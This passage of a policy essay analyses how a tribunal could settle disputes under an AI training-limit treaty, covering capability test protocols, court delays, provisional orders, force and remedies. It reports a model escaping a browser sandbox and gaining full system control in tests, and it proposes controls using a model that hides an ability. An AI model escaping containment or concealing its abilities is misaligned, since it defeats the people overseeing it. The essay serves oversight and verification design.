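OpenAI relied partly on its own experts' tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and escaped the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. It also found flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to give an ordinary user account full control. In Irregular's Astra runs, the model also broke into a browser's code, but with the sandbox switched off.

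A tribunal's experts could run OpenAI's two attacks on fresh machines. If the attacks worked, Irregular's failures on other targets would not matter, because the model would have shown that it can carry out these two. But two systems may not count as the "many" that the Critical level requires, and a browser may not count as a critical system. The model must also succeed "without human intervention", which OpenAI paraphrases as no person "guiding each step", a looser standard that allows more human help. Even if the experts agreed on the result of every experiment, the judges would still have to decide what these terms mean.

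OpenAI's finding deserves extra weight because, like an admission against interest, it made the company's own product slower and more expensive to release. It shouldn't get too much, though, because a reputation for having the most powerful model is also good for business.

### Experiments, words and forecasts

The tribunal should begin by asking both teams what result would change their minds. If A's experts say they would be convinced by a break-in carried out in front of them, the dispute is about facts, and the tribunal should order the test. If they say the break-in wouldn't count because the target was too weak, the dispute is about the treaty's wording, and the judges should decide it as they would any other legal question. Unless the tribunal asks this, a party can present its reading of the treaty as a scientific opinion.

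Some disputes are about the future, as when B argues that A's model will be dangerous once attackers have better tools. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. The following February, it estimated every 4.7 months. If the danger were two doublings away, it would arrive in 16 months on the older estimate and in just over nine on the newer one. AISI then found that two more models had beaten both trends, but it could not tell whether this was a new, faster trend, and more tests of A's current model would not settle that question.

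Judgements about weapons often mix all three kinds of question. Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. No one can settle the matter by letting a team build such a weapon. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. With only the original report, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that catastrophic risk was "very low". A tribunal could easily correct the count, but whether a risk is very low depends partly on a forecast and partly on what "very low" means.

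A tribunal is badly placed to make forecasts, but it can judge whether the treaty's technical staff made theirs reasonably, using the evidence they had. If the treaty allows a precautionary pause based on a forecast, the judges could then review the pause without predicting how AI will develop over the next year.

### Opposing experts

Normally each state brings its own experts, and the other state's lawyers question them. When Australia sued Japan over its whaling in the Antarctic, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the whaling was for scientific research. Japan's expert, Lars Walløe, told the court that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they set the number of whales to kill. In 2014 the court ruled against Japan because it found that the whaling programme's design was not reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It did not settle the scientific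 arguments.

Experts can be cross-examined only if they appear as witnesses. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the River Uruguay, Argentina and Uruguay had scientists speak as members of their legal teams, so nobody could cross-examine them. The court said it would have preferred them to appear as witnesses. Each side's lawyers should be able to ask the other side's experts how many prompts they tried, which attempts they threw away, and whether a human gave the model hints.

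A tribunal should also ask who controlled the experts' work. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but also that the public should not treat the testing as formal oversight. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says companies often set the scope of outside tests.

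The tribunal can appoint its own experts, as the court did in the Corfu Channel case. They would be independent of both states, but few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for or with AI developers. A single expert would also use only one method of eliciting the model's abilities, and the judges might follow the expert's report because they could not check it. It would be safer to appoint a panel of three and let both states comment on a draft of its report.

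Deferring to the Technical Body would be quicker. The Body would have the staff and the chips, and perhaps records of the model from before the dispute. However, it may have approved A's run, and the two great powers can veto much of its work. The judges could reasonably accept its test scores if it followed the agreed procedure, but should interpret the treaty's words themselves.

Joint testing is the best option if the model still exists. The tribunal would first have both teams of experts sign a list of the points they agree on. B's experts would then try to make the model show the banned ability while A's experts watched, and a neutral referee would score the attempts.

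### A protocol agreed in advance

After a dispute begins, each state will favour whichever harness or scoring rule helps its case, so the treaty has to set the rules before anyone knows the result. The protocol for a ban on breaking into protected systems might look like this.

1. *The model.* Inspectors test the final checkpoint, using the hash that A deposited during training to confirm that it is the right one. They also test a copy trained not to refuse. Safety filters stay off.
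2. *The targets.* A panel chooses 20 systems from categories listed in the treaty, in the latest versions and with their normal protections on. It chooses them after training has ended, so the model cannot have learned their newest flaws from its training data. The ban applies if the model breaks into five.
3. *Human help.* Naming the target is allowed. Suggesting where to look for a flaw is not.
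4. *Harness and tools.* The teams use one common harness, and each may add its own. The best result counts.
5. *The allowance.* The model gets 50 attempts at each system, with up to 10 million tokens for each attempt. For A's model this comes to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP in all, or 0.2 per cent of its declared training run. Testers also record the results at 1 million and 3 million tokens. If the score is still rising at the limit, a larger allowance would probably raise it further.
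6. *Extra training.* B's experts may train a copy for the task on A's premises, using up to one per cent of the original computation. Inspectors then watch A delete it.
7. *Scoring.* A success counts if the same attack works again on a fresh machine, whichever flaw it uses. Written rules cover refusals, crashes and cheating, and a referee who does not know which team ran an attempt decides the doubtful cases.
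8. *Controls.* Both teams also test a weak model and a model that hides an ability known to the panel, without being told which is which. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention checks its laboratories in a similar way, by sending them samples whose contents it already knows.
9. *Stopping.* Nobody may end the test early because they like the result. AISI has published software that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. A treaty could use a rule of this kind if it fixed the settings beforehand.
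10. *Records.* The testers keep every attempt, including abandoned ones, and may report to the tribunal without A's permission.

The protocol also has to protect A's parameters and the panel's test materials. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a sealed part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. They doubt that existing chips could keep out a determined state, so for now inspectors would probably have to watch the test on A's machines. They also suggest that the two states jointly build an AI tester, which could do the extra training without letting foreign staff handle the parameters.

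### What a failed test proves

Suppose A's model fails to break into any system. If it made 50 attempts at one of them, its true success rate there is probably below 6 per cent, but it need not be zero. A model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts has a 60 per cent chance of failing 50 in a row. An attacker using that model who could make 500 attempts would have a better than 99 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

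These figures apply only to the prompts, tools and allowance that the testers used. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, and MIRI argues that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

If testers fail to find the ability in A's model, the legal effect depends on who has the burden of proof. If B must prove that the model has the ability, B loses. If A must stop whenever it cannot rule the ability out, the failed test should clear A only if the same testers found the hidden ability in the control model and the scores had stopped rising before the allowance ran out. If the testers missed the hidden ability, their result is very little evidence that A's model lacks the ability, and the tribunal should order a new test by a different team.

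## What use is a ruling that comes after the training has ended?

Inspections, expert reports and repeated tests take time, and State A's training run lasts only 20 days. The Gambia filed its genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice on 11 November 2019, according to Libnanews' *Rohingyas* (2026). The court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya on 19 November 2026, seven years and eight days after the filing. In that time, A could have done 128 consecutive 20-day runs.

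### Days, months and years

Seven years is long but not unusual. Ukraine filed a case against Russia in January 2017, and the International Court of Justice (2024) gave its judgment on 31 January 2024. Australia's whaling case against Japan took just under four years. The judges' private deliberations alone can last many times longer than a training run. In the Myanmar case, they began on 29 January 2026, according to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *ICJ*, almost ten months before the judgment.

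Arbitration is usually faster. The South China Sea panel took about three and a half years, and the panel in the Moscow doping laboratory case took 11 months. But DeepSeek pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 in less than two months. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, an 11-month arbitration would finish before a run reached 10^24 FLOP only if the run used fewer than about 35 H100s, and a cluster that small would be among the hardest to find.

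The deadlines in the MIRI draft are much shorter. The table compares them with the court cases and shows how much A's 2,048 chips could do in each period, according to State B's figures.

| Step | Time | Computation meanwhile (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Accused state admits inspectors | 24 hours | 7 × 10^22 |
| Accused state acknowledges an inquiry | 36 hours | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| Accused state explains itself | 5 days | 3.5 × 10^23 |
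| A's disputed run | 20 days | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Doping arbitration | 11 months | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| South China Sea arbitration | 3.5 years | 8.9 × 10^25 |
| The Gambia against Myanmar | 7 years | 1.8 × 10^26 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. The drafters chose five days for AI because it moves quickly, and *If Anyone Builds It* adds that even five may be too long.

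On B's figures, A's run passes the ceiling a little over 14 days after it starts. If B complains after eight days, A must explain itself by day 13, and inspectors could enter on day 14, just before the run passes the ceiling. This assumes the Executive Council approves the inspection at once, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, and a training treaty should copy that rule. B could also save five days by asking for an inspection immediately, which Article X of the draft seems to allow if B has credible information.

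AI may change a great deal while a case is pending. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI had declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the leading models. Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain most of the gap. The Myanmar case took seven years, six times as long as those 14 months. Progress would presumably be slower under a treaty that restricted training and research, but a judgment that took as long could still concern a model that nobody uses any more.

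### Orders before judgment

Courts deal with delay by ordering provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights until judgment. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) lists five conditions that the International Court of Justice now applies.

1. The court appears, at first sight, to have jurisdiction. B would need the treaty clause giving advance consent.
2. The rights that the applicant wants to protect are plausible. In most recent cases the court has also looked for some evidence of a violation, so B would have to show more than a suspicion.
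3. The measure has a link to those rights.
4. Without the measure, the applicant's rights could suffer harm that no final judgment could repair.
5. The risk is real and imminent.

B would have most trouble with the fourth. A would point out that anyone can already download models trained with more than 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so one more would do no irreparable harm. B could answer that its right is to have A stay under the ceiling, and that A cannot undo an oversized run. B would have an easier argument if it asked only that A keep its records, because nobody can recover step times that A has erased.

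The court could order A to do four things:

- pause the run at the next checkpoint, and postpone the two later rounds
- keep its logs, code, scheduler entries and internal messages
- deposit the hash of the latest checkpoint and let inspectors seal an encrypted copy, to which A keeps the key
- report to the court on what it has done

A pause would cost A roughly $100,000 to $150,000 a day at rental prices, and A could resume from the checkpoint if the tribunal later ruled in its favor. Because a mistaken pause does little damage, a tribunal should order one on much weaker evidence than it would need for a final ruling.

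The fastest order on record appears to be the International Court of Justice's *LaGrand (Germany v. United States of America), Provisional Measures* (1999). Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death without telling them of their right to consular help. It had already executed Karl when Germany filed its case at 7.30 p.m. on 2 March 1999, the evening before Walter's execution was due. The United States objected that Germany had come very late and that the court should hear both sides first. The judges nevertheless ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, using for the first time a power to act on their own initiative that had been in the court's rules since 1936. According to *LaGrand and ICJ Provisional Measures*, they announced the order at 7.15 the next evening, less than 24 hours after Germany filed.

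Arizona executed Walter LaGrand despite a provisional order from the International Court of Justice that the United States try to prevent the execution while the case was pending. In 2001 the court ruled by thirteen votes to two that the United States had breached the order, and held for the first time that such orders are binding.

Other quick orders took six days (Paraguay against the United States, 1998) and 18 days (Ukraine against Russia, 2022). The order in the International Court of Justice's *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals (Mexico v. United States of America)* (2003) took 27 days, by which time A's run would have been over for a week. The order against Myanmar took 73 days. All these cases involved executions, war or mass killing. Saengkrai and Yüksel find that since 2001 the court has granted markedly fewer requests when neither life nor armed conflict is at stake. B would therefore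 have to persuade the judges that a dispute over the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is as urgent as those cases.

An order can also help B even if B is wrong about the computation. In 2017 the court told Russia not to maintain its restrictions on the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. Seven years later it found that Ukraine had not proved that the ban was racial discrimination, but that Russia had still broken the order by keeping the ban in place. If a court ordered A to pause and A kept training, A would breach the order even if its total turned out to be 9 × 10^23.

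But the penalty for ignoring an order is weak. The court usually just declares that the state broke the order. When Nicaragua broke one, Costa Rica had to ask for a second order, and the court refused to make Nicaragua pay for the extra proceedings. Since 2020, a committee of three judges has been able to monitor compliance, and under rules in force since February 2026, the court normally publishes states' reports. A training treaty could go further and specify that a state that breaks a pause order loses its chips.

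### A run that the court has never heard of

The International Court of Justice can act without a request, but only in a case that a state has already brought. It has no satellites or inspectors. If B first notices A's cluster on day 18, an order issued as quickly as the one in LaGrand would arrive on day 19.

A court with a pending case can still word its order to cover runs it does not know about. The 2020 order required Myanmar to prevent whole categories of acts covered by the Genocide Convention, such as killing members of the group, so it also applied to future attacks the court could not know about. A tribunal could similarly order A to report every run above 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the treaty's reporting threshold, until judgment. An unreported run above that size would then break the order, whether or not it exceeded the ceiling.

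Until a case is brought, only the treaty's own rules can stop a run in time. The Technical Body's power to order a pause may not be enough, because Article IV ties it to "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which do not include a disagreement over utilisation. An automatic pause would be better. Every large declared run could stop when it might have reached 7 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 55 per cent utilisation, and stay paused until inspectors had timed its steps. On A's cluster, the pause would come after about a week and need last only a few hours. The inspectors' measurements would have settled most of the worked case before A could break the ceiling.

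### If the limit changes during the run

Suppose the Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, uses the thirty-day emergency power to cut the ceiling to 8 × 10^23 FLOP at the end of the twelfth day. On A's figures, the run has used 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP by then and will reach the new ceiling late on day 18. On B's figures, it has used 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP and has already exceeded the ceiling.

Under Article 13 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds it when the act occurs, so A did nothing wrong in the first twelve days. But Article IV of the draft prohibits a "run exceeding" the threshold, and a judge who read that literally might condemn the whole run once the limit fell.

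On the fairest reading, the new limit governs whatever A does after it receives notice. If A is still under the limit, it may continue training until it reaches it. If A is already over, it must stop at the next checkpoint but owes nothing for the earlier training. A might object that the inspectors approved the whole run in writing. That approval is a good defence for what A did before the change, but it should not let A continue afterwards, because the treaty's terms made clear from the start that the thresholds could change.

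If the change lapses, A can resume from its checkpoint. If A ignored the lower limit in the meantime, it should still be in breach, because the limit was binding at the time. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General may renew a lapsed change, which could make a temporary limit permanent. It is also unclear whether a Council member can veto the change during the thirty days or only at the end.

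### Force before a ruling

Under Article XII, B could sabotage or bomb A's data centre without waiting for a ruling. B would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, though it could delay publication for security reasons. The Council would review the attack afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation.

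Scher and colleagues hope that their short deadlines will let states wait for a ruling before they act. But they argue that no treaty can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires, and that an explicit threat deters better than an unspoken one. Writing the power to act into the treaty also lets them limit it, for instance by forbidding annexation. They are probably right that no government would wait seven years if it believed that a training run might kill everyone.

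A treaty cannot widen the right to use force, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties. Article 51 of the Charter preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. B could argue that A consented to such strikes when it joined the agreement, but the agreement's Article XII covers states that never joined.

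Force is also hard to combine with fact-finding. B would want to strike before the run ends, because afterwards the parameters could be anywhere. But even by B's figures, A does not pass the ceiling until day 15. The strike might also destroy the chips and logs that could have proved B wrong, and the Council would then have to review the strike largely on B's evidence. If B were the United States or China, it could also block any finding against itself, because the Council decides by consensus.

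A treaty could reduce the danger by making any escalation depend on whether A refuses to pause, rather than on the disputed total. A tribunal could establish within a day or two whether A had stopped and let inspectors in. This would not solve the Charter problem, but an honest state could avoid an attack by pausing its training for a few days. The court could restrain B too. In 2017 it ordered both Ukraine and Russia not to aggravate their dispute, and it later found that Russia's invasion had violated that order.

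### Remedies after the training

Article IV bans training above the ceiling but not keeping or using the resulting model, so A could argue that its breach ended with the run. The general law of state responsibility partly answers this argument, because it requires a state that breaks an obligation to restore the situation that existed before the breach, if that is possible and not wildly disproportionate. Deleting the model's parameters is the closest A could come to doing so.

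The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has already ordered companies to delete trained models. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from improperly collected consumer data, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel. The FTC's settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company, required it to delete within 90 days any model built even partly from illegally collected data. The law firm Mintz (2024) cites Everalbum's compliance report of January 2022 as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The report proves only that Everalbum told the FTC it had destroyed them, although a false report would have been risky.

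The FTC later reached similar settlements with the education company Edmodo, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, and WW (formerly Weight Watchers). WW and its subsidiary Kurbo also paid $1.5 million. In *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), Davis Wright Tremaine expected that deletion might become a standard penalty even in cases that are not mainly about a model. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* bases the remedy partly on the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong, and distinguishes orders about how a company got its data from orders about how it used a model. A tribunal would need a third ground, because A's data and uses might be lawful and only the amount of computation unlawful.

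Deletion is much less reliable against a state. The parameters of A's model fit on a pocket drive, and inspectors who watch A erase one copy cannot know whether there is another. If A has published the model, deletion achieves nothing. A might also have distilled it into another model, and A's engineers would remember what they had learned. The 90 days that Everalbum had would give A ample time to copy, publish or distil the model, so the tribunal should have it sealed before considering deletion.

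A ban on using the model is easier to enforce than a ban on possessing it. Answering millions of people's questions takes many chips, and most of those would be in declared data centres. Inspectors could compare the parameters loaded there with the sealed checkpoint. A little further training would change the model's hash completely but leave most parameters close to their old values, so the comparison would still expose a lightly disguised copy. But a military office using one copy on a few chips could escape notice.

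Under Article XI the Council can make A surrender hardware. Unlike parameters, chips can be counted and A cannot copy them. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so A's cluster would be worth some $64 million, more than twenty times what the run would have cost at rental prices. Taking the whole cluster would be excessive if A had passed the ceiling by 6 per cent through rounds it had openly declared. The tribunal could instead order some of the chips into storage for a year.

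Compensation is a poor remedy in these disputes, because B would have to show a financial loss, and a rival's slightly larger model does not cause one by itself. It is also slow. The court ruled in 2005 that Uganda was responsible for its conduct in the Congo, but did not set the compensation, $325 million, until 2022. The Rio Times' *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide* (2026) reports that the payments in the Myanmar case are still unsettled.

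### Why rule at all?

A judgment issued several years later cannot prevent the harm that the treaty is meant to prevent. If A's model was dangerous, the danger existed long before the ruling. If it was harmless, the model is probably obsolete by then, and the ruling may seem to be only of historical interest despite its expense.

Before the Myanmar judgment, Verfassungsblog's *Remedies as the Real Test in The Gambia v Myanmar* (2026) treated the remedies as the sign of what the court thought a genocide judgment was for. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), those remedies included orders to let the Rohingya return safely and to stop violations that were still going on, such as Myanmar's failure to investigate and prosecute the crimes. A ruling on a training run, however old, would also matter if A had been hiding chips or refusing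 inspectors since the run, because the tribunal could order A to stop.

A ruling would also clarify the rules for everyone else. A's case could depend on whether recalculated work counts and whether later rounds belong to the first run, and the same questions would arise in hundreds of later cases. A judgment formally binds only the parties, but other developers would be rash to ignore it. Waiting for a dispute between two states is a poor way to get an answer, so the treaty should let the Technical Body ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion before anyone trains.

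Governments that might join sanctions also need grounds. Few would cut off trade with A on B's word, especially if B's evidence were secret. A reasoned judgment from a body that heard both sides would give them better grounds and make it harder for A to dismiss the sanctions as a rival's pretext. A provisional order can do some of this within weeks. Saengkrai and Yüksel point out that in South Africa's case against Israel, the court's finding of a real and imminent risk to Palestinians' rights also put other governments on notice of their own duty to help prevent genocide.

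How well a late ruling deters A depends on what A hopes to gain. If A expects a slightly better commercial model, even a one-in-ten chance of losing $64 million worth of chips may be enough to deter it. Delay weakens the threat, since the leaders who approve a run may be out of office seven years later. Deposited hashes help because they keep a case provable for as long as A has to fear it. But a government that expects a superintelligence to give it lasting control over its rivals will not be deterred by a judgment it could later ignore. Only a measure that stops the run in time would work against that government.
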